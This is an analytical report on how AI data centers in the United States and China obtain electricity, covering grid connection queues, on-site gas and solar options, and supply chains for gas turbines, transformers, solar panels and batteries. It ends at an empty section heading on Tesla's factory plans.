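On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Trump (2026), *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, declared that the pledge carried out national policy.

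More than 200 companies had signed the pledge by July, but it is not binding (Moon, 2026, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked one of the signers, the utility Duke Energy, to turn its promise into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*). In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit how much of data centers' costs other customers pay. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

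*Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts doubted the pledge would shield households. A company that pays for its own plant still competes with utilities for turbines, gas and workers, which can raise everyone's bills.

AI companies can afford the transmission they need. Buckeye, a power supplier in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Northern Virginia, mostly data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Building a data center in Virginia costs $11–12 billion per gigawatt by Song and colleagues' figures, and the chips usually cost more than the building. An AI company would pay twice as much for a connection that came two years sooner, but utilities often can't offer one.

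### On-site power as a way past the queue

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating electricity at the data center. The research firm Halcyon has identified 28 GW of gas plants under development for this purpose, and SemiAnalysis expects developers to build more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power, according to Majkut and colleagues. Many of the gas plants may never open, and some owners will want a grid connection later.

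xAI took this route in Memphis in 2024. The grid could supply only about 8 MW at first, so the company brought in mobile gas turbines and had 100,000 GPUs running about four months after work began. A 150 MW grid connection followed months later. The turbines also brought a long dispute over air pollution, and xAI ran them for about a year before the county issued a permit.

A site that never connects to the grid also has to provide its own reserve. If it needs 1 GW and uses 100 MW turbines, the owner has to buy eleven or twelve instead of ten, or add batteries and diesel generators, because one turbine will sometimes be broken while another is down for maintenance. Large turbines also have waiting lists of several years, so gas is no longer always the quick option.

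### What an earlier start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues tried to put a price on time. They modeled AI training sites across the continental United States with four sources of power: the grid, on-site gas with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. Every option had to supply the same chips with the same reliability. The researchers then added the value of the computing a company loses while it waits:

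> speed-adjusted cost = cost per kilowatt-hour + value of lost computing per kilowatt-hour

The conventional solar design converts the panels' direct current to alternating current and back for the chips. The other design uses direct current throughout, which makes electricity 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheaper on average. That works out to average costs of about 50 cents for the conventional design and 41 cents for the direct-current one. Both are several times what American industry pays for grid power.

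The direct-current design was therefore rarely the cheapest on electricity cost alone. With the cost of lost computing included, it was the cheapest of the four designs in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants arrived faster than expected.

A rough calculation for a 1 GW site shows why time matters so much, though the result is fragile. If the site holds 600,000 H100 chips that each earn $2 an hour, it brings in about $10.5 billion a year. Using solar power at 41 cents per kWh instead of grid power at 8 cents adds about $2.9 billion a year in costs. If the developer can build the solar site in two years but would wait seven for the grid, it gains five years of computing. At the study's 7% discount rate, those five years are worth about $43 billion, while the extra electricity cost over 25 years is about $37 billion.

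The solar site is the better choice only if the whole $10.5 billion counts as a loss from waiting. A company that knows it has no power can postpone buying the chips or install them somewhere else. If half the income would have gone to pay for chips and buildings, the five years are worth about $21 billion and waiting becomes the better choice. A shorter queue, such as the one in Dallas, also weakens the case for solar. The study's argument for solar is therefore most convincing for companies that already own chips they can't power.

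Space also limits on-site solar. At the average American solar capacity factor of 24%, supplying 1 GW around the clock takes more than 4 GW of panels, not counting the extra needed for winter. Those panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometers, which rules out most places near a large city. That may be why most planned on-site power uses gas.

### How a Chinese data center gets connected

A Chinese developer deals with fewer organizations than an American one but needs permission to use energy, which American developers generally don't need. The developer registers the project with the local government and obtains land. Any project that will use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year must also pass an energy review, usually by the province, before construction starts. A 1 GW site running constantly would use about 1,750 times that amount.

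China's provinces have had targets for energy use, so officials have had to decide which projects get a share of the permitted energy. A 1 GW data center would add roughly 6% to the electricity use of Ningxia, one of the western hubs. Near Beijing and Shanghai, where many companies want to build, a data center's energy quota became a scarce asset. The central government has since loosened the limits by excluding renewable power from the energy totals, and it is replacing energy targets with carbon targets.

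The review also covers efficiency, usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. New large data centers in China must have a PUE of 1.25 or less, and those in the national hubs 1.2 or less. A site drawing 1 GW has 833 MW for computing equipment at a PUE of 1.2, and 800 MW at 1.25. The government also wants new data centers in the hubs to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, which they can do partly by buying certificates.

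The developer applies for a connection to State Grid or, in the far south, China Southern Power Grid. The same company runs the transmission lines and the local network and carries out the connection studies, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a utility and a regional operator to agree. Rules from 2020 give grid companies about 32 working days, excluding construction, for their own paperwork on a typical high-voltage customer with two supply lines. A gigawatt-scale site needs more study. In towns, grid companies generally also pay for the connection up to the edge of the site and recover the cost from all customers, which American politicians are trying to prevent in the United States.

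China has separate rules for dedicated lines from wind and solar farms. By September 2026, 24 provinces had issued their own versions, Xinhuanet reported, and 12 of the approved projects, more than 10%, were for computing sites. Under the national rules, the customer must get at least 30% of its electricity from the farm. For a 1 GW data center, that would take about 1.3 GW of wind turbines at China's average wind output. The public grid can supply the rest, so a dedicated line reduces the load on the grid but seldom replaces the grid connection.

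Twelve approvals in the 16 months after the national rules appeared is a slow start, and an approved project may be years from operating. Scarce quotas near the coast also delay projects in China. Developers and local governments cancelled more than 100 data center projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, according to press reports, compared with 11 in 2023. Weak demand and poor planning seem to explain most of those cancellations better than a lack of electricity does.

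Comparable waiting times for Chinese cities are hard to find, so the case that China connects data centers faster rests mainly on indirect evidence. For example, State Grid takes about two years to build a line that might take an American company ten. The National Energy Administration expects computing's electricity use to grow by at least 100 TWh a year until 2030, equivalent to connecting eleven 1 GW sites a year and running them constantly. That would be a much harder test of the system than any it has faced so far.

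### Abilene and Zhangbei

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has gone up quickly. Crusoe, the company that built it, started construction in June 2024, and the first two buildings, which needed roughly 200 MW, were running by September 2025, about 15 months later. Crusoe planned to switch on six more buildings in 2026, bringing the total to 1.2 GW about two years after construction began.

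But Lancium, which owns the land, had been preparing the site since about 2021, originally for bitcoin mining, and was already arranging a large grid connection when the AI companies arrived. Counted from then, time to power is closer to five years. The developers also added an on-site gas plant of about 360 MW.

Alibaba's data centers in Zhangbei, a windy county about 200 km northwest of Beijing, are among China's largest. Alibaba agreed to build there in 2015 and opened the first halls in September 2016, which is about as long as the first two buildings in Abilene took. The Zhangbei halls were much smaller, though, and Alibaba built them for ordinary cloud computing. It expanded the site in stages over the following decade, so the grid could grow with it.

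Zhangbei therefore doesn't show whether a Chinese company could get 1 GW at one site within two years. Its history suggests that Chinese developers have no great advantage in putting up the first buildings. Any advantage is more likely to come in the years before construction, when Lancium was still arranging its connection.

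## Turbines and transformers: who can make them, and how fast

Every data center on the grid needs transformers, and most new American power plants that can run around the clock need gas turbines. American buyers now wait years for large transformers and large gas turbines. China makes more transformers than any other country and builds the turbines for its own coal, hydropower and wind plants, but it has only recently begun to design large gas turbines.

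### Gas turbines and the kinds China makes in bulk

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine fixed to the ground. A compressor squeezes air, burners heat it with natural gas, and the hot gas spins rows of blades that turn a generator. A large turbine on its own converts about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to boil water for a steam turbine, which raises the figure to about 60%.

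The blades nearest the flame are the hardest part to make in a gas turbine. They have to withstand more than 2,000°F (about 1,100°C) while spinning over 50 times a second, according to *Gas Turbines Become Big Business*, from the US National Association of Manufacturers. In the largest turbines, the gas is hotter than the metal's melting point. To keep the blades solid, makers cast each one as a single crystal, blow cooling air through channels inside it, and coat it with a ceramic that contains the rare earth yttrium. Few foundries can cast such blades, and they also supply aircraft engine makers.

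BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* finds that deliveries are now limited mostly by the supply of parts and materials for final assembly, such as castings, large forgings, special alloys and generators. Skilled labor is also short. *Electrical Contractor* describes the work on the turbine's hottest parts as highly specialized and done by hand.

Steam turbines are easier to make than gas turbines because their hottest parts reach only about 600°C. Three state-owned Chinese groups, Dongfang Electric, Harbin Electric and Shanghai Electric, build them for coal and nuclear plants at home and abroad. Dongfang and Harbin also built the 16 hydropower turbines at the Baihetan dam, which at 1 GW each are the largest in the world. Chinese companies supplied nearly all of the wind turbines that China installed in 2025, a record year. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine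 backlog climbs to 116 GW* that wind orders at GE Vernova, the largest American maker of wind turbines, fell sharply in the second quarter of 2026 because of weak demand in the United States.

Gas plants supply about 40% of American electricity but only about 3% of China's. A worldwide shortage of gas turbines therefore slows the United States far more than China, which can build coal plants without buying anything from the backlogged gas turbine makers.

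### Three makers and their waiting lists

Three companies dominate the gas turbine market: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Together they have about 66% of world manufacturing capacity, according to BloombergNEF's database of 44 assembly plants. The table's figures are from mid-2026 and come mostly from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) and Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

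| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm orders | 53 GW | 69 GW | 32–35 GW |
| Firm orders plus reservations | 116 GW | 90–100 GW expected by September | no figure given |
| Yearly output | 20 GW, the target rate for late 2026 | 15–16 GW in 2026 | no figure given |
| Planned expansion | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines | double the 2024 level |
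| Delivery of a new order | 2031 | about three years | up to five years |

GE Vernova's 116 GW and Siemens Energy's 69 GW, which headlines usually compare, count different things. GE Vernova's total includes 63 GW of reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production schedule before a firm order. Siemens Energy's figure appears to count only firm orders. It had about 60 GW in the spring, then booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW in the next quarter, which gives 69 GW. Siemens Energy therefore appears to have more firm orders than GE Vernova, 69 GW to 53 GW.

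GE Vernova's output target also deserves some caution. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, and was aiming for 20 GW a year by the third quarter. Meanwhile, it signed agreements for another 52 GW in the first nine months of the year and expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by December, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

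Siemens Energy has a three-year wait despite having more than four years of output on order. Its production is growing, and some customers don't want delivery right away. An executive told S&P Global in June that the company was "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year and that places for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa described five-year delivery times across the industry in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). He put world demand at over 100 GW a year, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before COVID-19.

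### How many turbines go to the United States

American buyers accounted for about 40% of Siemens Energy's new turbine orders in the last quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Siemens Energy Posts Record Orders as AI Data Centers Fuel Profit Surge*. The company said in a statement carried by tED magazine that orders have grown since, mainly because of American demand. Jaffe reported that Mitsubishi took 10 orders for large turbines in the spring quarter of 2026, four from the United States and six for Japan. Each company's figures cover only one quarter, and Mitsubishi's count turbines, not gigawatts.

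Forty percent is still reasonable for a rough estimate. BloombergNEF expects world manufacturing capacity to rise by 35 GW to 102 GW a year by 2030, which puts it at about 67 GW now. The three leaders' capacity would then rise from about 44 GW to 72 GW. If 40% of that went to American buyers, they would receive about 29 GW of turbines a year by 2030. Those turbines would provide about 22 GW of firm capacity at the credit PJM gives gas plants.

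That is also about how much NERC expects summer peak load to rise each year. Steam turbines in combined-cycle plants would add to the total, while replacing old plants and supplying industrial users would subtract from it. So by the end of the decade, the planned factories could roughly keep pace with American demand growth if upstream suppliers can keep up, which they can't do until about 2029.

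Data centers are only one cause of the shortage. In May 2025, the head of GE Vernova's gas business called them "one of the smaller slivers" of demand (Axios, *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says*, 2025), and only about a third of the company's 21 GW of reservations were linked to them. ServerNews reported that by November 2026, data center operators made up 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers. That share understates their influence, because many utilities are ordering turbines to supply data centers.

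### Why the makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have reason to fear another bust. American developers ordered huge numbers of gas turbines around 2000, and sales collapsed a few years later. Gas turbines were "dead" as recently as 2022 and 2023, according to an industry source in POWER Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch*. BloombergNEF warns that weaker demand from AI, construction delays or cheaper batteries could again leave factories underused.

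The three leaders are therefore adding machines and shifts to existing plants and building almost no new plants. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026 and planned to reach 400 by December. This approach costs little if demand falls, but it limits how fast output can rise. An analyst quoted by Jaffe said GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on firm orders for later years.

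Technology companies could take on some of the risk. Semafor reported in March 2025 that long-term supply contracts would help manufacturers justify new capacity to their investors, but that technology companies had bought turbines only in one-off sales. The reservations made since then shift some of the risk to buyers, but a deposit on a few turbines commits the buyer to much less than a ten-year purchase agreement would.

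Smaller makers are gaining from the shortage. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea is more than doubling its capacity because of American orders, and Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, which makes gas turbines, is expanding by almost 80%. Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But BloombergNEF estimates that all the makers outside the top three will together supply only about a fifth of the new capacity.

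Some data center developers avoid the wait for large turbines by using many small ones. Siemens Energy agreed in September 2026 to supply 119 small turbines for mobile power units, whose customers include data centers, according to *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026). The turbines total just over 1.7 GW, or about 14 MW each, so a 1 GW site would need around 70 before counting spares. Small turbines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. Those derived from jet engines also use parts that aircraft makers need, which limits how many can be built.

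### How far China's gas turbines have come

For decades, Chinese companies assembled large gas turbines under license from foreign partners and imported the parts that run hottest. Dongfang worked with Mitsubishi, Harbin with General Electric, and Shanghai Electric with Siemens and later Ansaldo. The foreign companies did not share their blade designs.

China's first domestically developed large gas turbine, Dongfang's 50 MW G50, began commercial operation in Guangdong province in 2023. The largest Western machines produce about ten times as much power. China's state-owned aircraft engine maker has developed a 110 MW turbine, and another state-owned company first fired a 300 MW prototype in Shanghai in October 2024. A prototype usually needs thousands of hours of operation before power companies and their insurers will trust it, so China is unlikely to export many turbines of that size before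 the end of the decade.

Chinese manufacturers have started selling to data center projects. According to Chinese press reports from early 2026, Dongfang won an order for 20 G50 turbines, about 1 GW in total, for a data center project in Canada. That would be an export of Chinese turbine technology, though a small one compared with the more than 100 GW the world now orders each year. Jereh, an oilfield equipment maker from Shandong province, has announced several contracts since late 2025, each worth over $100 million, to supply gas-fired generator sets for data centers in North America. Jereh assembles the sets but buys the turbines from Western makers, so its sales add assembly capacity but don't increase the supply of turbines.

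China's biggest gas turbines would need a redesign and American permission before they could be sold in the United States. A large gas turbine turns at a speed set by the grid, 3,000 revolutions a minute on China's 50-hertz grid and 3,600 on America's 60-hertz grid, so makers design separate versions for the two markets. For the next few years, Chinese companies will probably do more to ease the shortage by supplying blades and castings to Western makers than by selling complete turbines. Several are already growing fast in that business.

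### What makes large transformers slow to build

A transformer consists of two coils of wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other:

> output voltage = input voltage × (turns in output coil ÷ turns in input coil)

If a transformer's input coil has 1,000 turns at 345 kV and its output coil has 100 turns, the output is 34.5 kV. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are nearly the same as megawatts.

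Large power transformers, usually rated at 100 MVA or more, connect power plants and big customers to transmission lines. A 1 GW data center might use five 300 MVA units, so that four could carry the load if one failed. Much smaller transformers then bring the voltage down to what the servers can use. The site would need at least 400 of these if each were rated at 2.5 MVA. They resemble the distribution transformers that utilities put on poles and in metal boxes to serve homes and shops, though most of those are smaller.

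Each large power transformer is nearly custom-made and often weighs over 200 tonnes. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, wrap it in paper, dry the assembly for days and then test it at voltages well above its rating. If it fails, they have to take it apart. A new winder needs years of practice before working on the largest units alone. Smaller transformers have more standard designs, so factories can build them with more machines and less training.

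Both kinds of transformer normally need grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up in one direction, which lets it magnetize and demagnetize with little energy loss. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes it in the United States, while China makes more than any other country. In 2025, Cleveland-Cliffs cancelled its plan to convert a closed West Virginia mill into a transformer factory, despite the shortage.

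### The American shortage

The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that American supply would fall short of demand that year by 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers. It expected imports to provide about 80% of the power transformers and half of the distribution transformers. Most of the large imported units come from countries such as South Korea and Mexico. The average wait for a power transformer was about 128 weeks, or two and a half years. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* notes that waits for large transformers have stretched from months to years.

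A 30% deficit delays most of the missing transformers rather than cancelling them, and buyers who can pay more or accept a standard design get theirs first. AI companies are in a good position to do that. Five large transformers might cost $40 million, less than half a percent of the $11–12 billion that Song and colleagues give for a gigawatt of data center buildings in Virginia. Ordinary utilities can't bid as freely, because regulators limit what they can charge their customers.

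Data centers' orders for electrical equipment have grown very fast. GE Vernova took about $600 million of these orders in 2024 and $900 million in roughly the first nine months of 2025, Utility Dive reported. In the first half of 2026 it took more than $5 billion, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. These orders include switchgear and other equipment as well as transformers.

Manufacturers have responded with new American factories:

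- **Hitachi Energy** is spending $457 million on a plant for large power transformers in Virginia, due to open in 2028.
- **Siemens Energy** is adding large power transformers to its site in Charlotte, North Carolina, with production due around the start of 2027.
- **Eaton** is building a $340 million plant in South Carolina for the medium-sized transformers that data centers use, due in 2027.

GE Vernova has mostly bought capacity that already existed. It took full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE in early 2026, which added $5 billion to its backlog, according to GE Vernova (2026). It has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes components for high-voltage equipment, ServerNews reported. Acquisitions like these give the buyer more control over its supplies, but they don't by themselves increase the number of transformers made.

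New solid-state transformers could eventually help because they use fast electronic switches and a much smaller core, so they need less electrical steel and copper. A large cloud company has ordered a 6 MW unit from GE Vernova, according to ServerNews. Most early designs would replace the many medium-sized transformers inside a data center, but the site would still need large ones at its substation.

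### How many transformers the United States buys from China

China reportedly has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. Its factories mainly serve its own grid, but exports grew by more than a third in 2025 to about 65 billion yuan ($9 billion). Press reports put Chinese delivery times at about a year, less than half the American average.

According to a widely repeated figure that press reports attribute to Wood Mackenzie, American imports of "high-power" transformers from China rose from under 1,500 in 2022 to over 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. The trade has probably grown a lot, but the 8,000 can't all be the large transformers that utilities put in major substations. At 100 MVA each, they would have a total capacity of 800 GW, more than the peak load of the United States. The Department of Energy counted only about 750 large power transformers bought in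 the United States in 2019, from all suppliers.

American customs statistics divide liquid-filled transformers into units of up to 0.65 MVA, 0.65 to 10 MVA and above 10 MVA, with no "high-power" category. The count of 8,000 makes more sense if most were in the middle group, which solar farms, batteries and data centers use in large numbers. At 2.5 MVA each, 8,000 units would total 20 GW. That capacity matters to developers, but it doesn't mean that the high-voltage grid depends on China.

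### Tariffs, security and the cost of a cut-off

The United States has charged an extra 25% tariff on most Chinese electrical equipment since President Trump's first term. In 2025 it raised tariffs on imported steel, including electrical steel, to 50%. An AI company can easily absorb a 25% tariff on an $8 million transformer. The steel tariffs are more of a problem for the new American factories, because they raise the cost of electrical steel, which has only one domestic supplier.

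American officials also worry about sabotage. In 2019 the government took a large Chinese transformer newly arrived in Houston to a national laboratory for inspection, but it never published evidence of a hidden device. Trump signed an order in 2020 that let the government block foreign equipment from the high-voltage grid, and the Biden administration suspended it the next year. A transformer's core and coils contain no software, so the plausible risks lie in the attached electronics, such as monitors and voltage controls, which a buyer can inspect or replace. A deliberate weakness in the insulation is harder to rule out.

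If China stopped selling transformers to the United States, the shortage would mostly be of medium-sized units. Factories in Mexico, South Korea and the United States could replace many of them within a year or two, at higher prices. In the meantime, data centers would outbid solar developers and utilities for the remaining supply, so the shortage might affect AI less than the rest of the power system. A short cut-off would hurt the United States more than China, whose factories would lose some profitable sales but have other customers waiting, including China's own grid companies.

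China has more leverage over American power plants through yttrium, which is used in gas turbines, than through transformers. The United States gets nearly all of its yttrium from China, which has required export licenses for it since April 2025. Prices outside China rose steeply over the following months. Each turbine uses only a small amount, so stockpiles could supply turbine makers for a while, but opening new refineries elsewhere would take years. China can restrict yttrium with little harm to its own power supply because it needs few gas turbines.

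The United States and its allies have less to threaten China with in return. They could withhold large gas turbines and spare parts for those already running in China. This would hurt cities that rely on gas plants to meet peak evening demand, but it would not affect China's coal, hydropower and wind plants. It would also give Chinese manufacturers a protected home market in which to improve their own turbines.

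### What money can speed up within two years

More spending could end the shortage of **small and medium-sized transformers** by about the end of 2028. Companies can build and staff factories for them in one to two years, and several factories are close to opening. A shortage of electrical steel could still limit production, but American buyers can import the steel from Japan and South Korea if they pay the tariff.

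Large power transformers will take longer. Hitachi Energy announced its Virginia factory in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028, and its workers will then have to learn the trade. Buying more from China would be the fastest way to shorten the wait, since its existing factories deliver sooner, but American policy is a bigger obstacle than price. Without those imports, the shortage will probably last until the end of the decade.

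Manufacturers also can't end the shortage of large gas turbines within two years, however much buyers offer. GE Vernova is taking orders for 2031 and doesn't expect to reach 24 GW a year until 2028. Training blade makers and qualifying new foundries both take time. A rich buyer can still get turbines sooner by buying another developer's place in line, restoring a used machine or running many small ones.

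However, buying someone else's place in line doesn't increase the number of turbines. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August 2026 that American buyers and data centers had taken so much of the company's capacity that many other customers were postponing their decisions, as Jaffe reported. AI companies can therefore keep growing during the shortage, as long as other buyers are willing to wait or can't match their price.

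## Solar panels and batteries: manufacturing and trade

A developer who can't get a gas turbine can try to run a data center on solar panels and batteries. The world's solar panel factories can make far more than customers buy, but most of those factories are in China, and the United States taxes or restricts much of what they sell.

### From silicon to panel

Most solar panels begin as polysilicon, which is silicon refined until it is almost perfectly pure. Factories melt it, grow it into large crystals called ingots, and saw the ingots into wafers little thicker than a hair. Cell factories treat each wafer so that light drives an electric current through it, and add metal contacts to collect the current. Panel factories then wire the cells together and seal them behind glass. Panel assembly is the cheapest stage to set up and takes the least expertise.

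China's output figures in the table are for 2024 and come from its industry ministry. The American figures, except for polysilicon, show capacity in mid-2026. The wafer entry is an estimate.

| Stage | China: yearly output | China: yearly capacity | United States: yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 1.82 million tonnes, enough for about 900 GW of panels | 95% of the world's | under 2% of the world's |
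| Wafers | 753 GW | over 1,000 GW | a few GW at most |
| Cells | 654 GW | over 1,000 GW | 3.2 GW |
| Panels | 588 GW | over 1,000 GW | 66 GW |

China's polysilicon share is for 2025 and comes from S&P Global. The American share is for 2024 and comes from the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026). The American share was 50% in 2005.

American factories' capacity to make solar panels grew from 42.5 GW a year at the end of 2024 to 55 GW in mid-2025 and about 66 GW in mid-2026, according to the *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) and earlier editions from the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), the industry's American trade group. SEIA rates panels by their direct-current output, which gives higher figures than the EIA's. The mid-2026 capacity would more than cover the 43.2 GW of panels the country installed in 2025.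 But new factories take time to reach full output, and actual production in 2025 was probably nearer 30 GW.

Most of these factories assemble imported cells. In June 2026 the United States could make only 3.2 GW of silicon cells a year, with another 25 GW under construction, according to TaiyangNews' *SEIA* (2026). It had made no wafers since 2016, until a plant opened in Michigan in 2025. Wood Mackenzie, the research firm that co-writes SEIA's reports, said the country could therefore produce every major part of a panel again, though it can do so only in small quantities.

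First Solar, the largest American manufacturer, makes its panels from a thin film of cadmium telluride, so it needs no polysilicon, wafers or silicon cells. Its American factories can make roughly 14 GW of panels a year. The other 52 GW or so of American panel capacity needs silicon cells, and domestic factories could supply about 6% of them.

Federal subsidies help explain the imbalance. Since 2023, manufacturers have earned a tax credit of 7 cents per watt for panels and 4 cents for cells. Panel lines are also cheaper and quicker to build than cell lines, so companies started with panels.

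### Overcapacity in China

Chinese companies rushed to build this capacity after 2020, with cheap loans and help from local governments. Panel prices in China fell from about 1.8 yuan per watt in early 2023 to under 0.7 yuan (10 cents) in 2025. Six of the largest manufacturers lost around 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in the first half of 2025, according to press reports. The White House found that unsold polysilicon had reached 400,000 tons by the end of 2024, enough for about 200 GW of panels.

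China's government began a campaign against price wars in mid-2025. Polysilicon makers cut output that year by more than a quarter, and prices partly recovered. In December, several of them set up a joint company to buy and close surplus factories. China's competition regulator warned them in January 2026 not to agree on output or prices, which made the plan harder to carry out. In April, the government ended its 9% tax rebate on solar exports. Meanwhile, the slump in Chinese solar installations has weakened demand at home.

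CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* argues that these losses are leaving China with fewer, stronger companies rather than giving American manufacturers an opening. Something similar happened after 2012, when European subsidies collapsed and the United States imposed its first duties on Chinese panels. Several big Chinese manufacturers failed, but the industry as a whole later grew many times larger.

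The idle factories matter more for AI than the losses do, because China could probably use them to raise its panel output by several hundred gigawatts a year without building any more.

### American tariffs and supplier rules

The United States has taxed Chinese panels since 2012, and Chinese companies responded by moving production to Southeast Asia. In 2025 the United States put duties of up to 3,500% on panels and cells from Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, as Rogelberg reported. Production then moved to countries such as Indonesia, Laos and India, and American manufacturers filed new complaints against those countries.

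A broader measure took effect on 4 December 2026. It adds a 15% tariff on ingots, wafers, cells and panels from almost every country, and sets minimum import prices:

- $21 per kilogram for polysilicon
- $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers
- 22 cents per watt for cells
- 38 cents per watt for panels

An importer who brings in panels at 25 cents per watt must pay the 13-cent difference plus the 15% tariff of nearly 4 cents, which brings the cost to about 42 cents before any older duties. Panels for large American solar farms cost an average of 33 cents per watt in the second quarter of 2026, according to SEIA, already more than three times the Chinese price.

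American factories that import cells will pay more too. SEIA expects the measure to favor companies that make their own cells and to make new cell and wafer plants harder to finance. A company can avoid the new duties on its imports by committing to build a factory for polysilicon, ingots, wafers or cells, if it starts construction by 20 January 2029.

Tax law also discourages the use of Chinese equipment. Solar farms and batteries that start construction in 2026 or later lose their federal tax credits if too much of their equipment comes from companies with ties to China. For projects started in 2026, other suppliers must account for at least 40% of equipment costs for a solar farm and 55% for a battery, and both minimums rise each year. The Treasury still hasn't fully defined which companies count as Chinese-linked. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026) described the manufacturing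 industry as "gripped by uncertainty" over these rules.

None of this is likely to stop solar construction soon. Developers started work on 216 to 240 GW of projects before the credit deadline in July 2026, so those projects keep their credits and should keep developers busy until 2030. But SEIA expects the country to install only about 44 GW a year through 2031, roughly what it installed in 2025, even though demand for power is rising. It blames the lack of growth on permits and grid connections as much as on prices. Rogelberg also cites an October 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that solar tariffs had raised energy costs, slowed the adoption of solar and eliminated jobs for installers.

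### Grid batteries and inverters

Nearly all new grid batteries use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are cheaper and safer than most car batteries but heavier. China makes almost all of these cells and more than 90% of the graphite for their negative electrodes. In 2025 Chinese factories made about 1,750 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of lithium batteries for vehicles and storage.

At the start of 2026, American factories could make roughly 20 GWh of grid battery cells a year. Developers installed about 45 GWh of grid batteries in 2025, so most of the cells came from abroad. This gap could close faster than the one in solar cells. American companies built large factories for car batteries and then sold fewer electric cars than they expected, so several are converting production lines to grid batteries. LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company with factories in Michigan, planned about 50 GWh of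 grid battery capacity in North America by the end of 2026. Grid batteries also keep their federal tax credit into the 2030s if they meet the supplier rules.

Inverters turn the direct current from panels and batteries into alternating current. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of the world's solar inverters in 2024. Inverters run on software and often connect to the internet, so American officials worry that someone in China could switch off many of them at once.

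On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters, though importers can still sell models it had already approved. An executive order in August went further and restricted power equipment from Chinese and some other foreign companies. The Solar Energy Industries Association says the order's effect depends on guidance due by late December. Japanese and European companies already sell large inverters in the United States, and some make them there, so American developers have more alternatives to Chinese inverters than to Chinese battery cells.

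### China's limits on exporting the technology

China's government is trying to keep manufacturing know-how at home while its companies continue selling the products. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 12 solar manufacturing technologies (Howe, *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of methods for making some thin wafers, advanced layered cells and a cheaper form of polysilicon production, and restrict exports of the main high-efficiency cell designs (TOPCon, HJT and XBC). Finished panels are exempt (ChinaTechNews.com, *Beyond Solar Panels*, 2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final list appears.

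China's export rules on batteries have shifted along with its trade talks with the United States. In October 2025 China announced controls on lithium-ion batteries, artificial graphite and the equipment to make them, then suspended them a month later, as HSF Kramer's *China suspends export controls on lithium batteries and artificial graphite anode materials* (2025) explains. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China has also suspended stricter checks on graphite sales to the United States until 27 January, Xinhua reported.

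If the suspensions lapsed, the controls would hurt American battery factories more than battery buyers. The controls cover finished cells only above 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and grid cells store well under 200. A developer could therefore still import complete grid batteries, but a new factory in Michigan might struggle to get graphite and machines. The solar controls would work the same way, because the United States could still buy Chinese panels but would find it harder to compete in making them.

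### Tesla's factory plans

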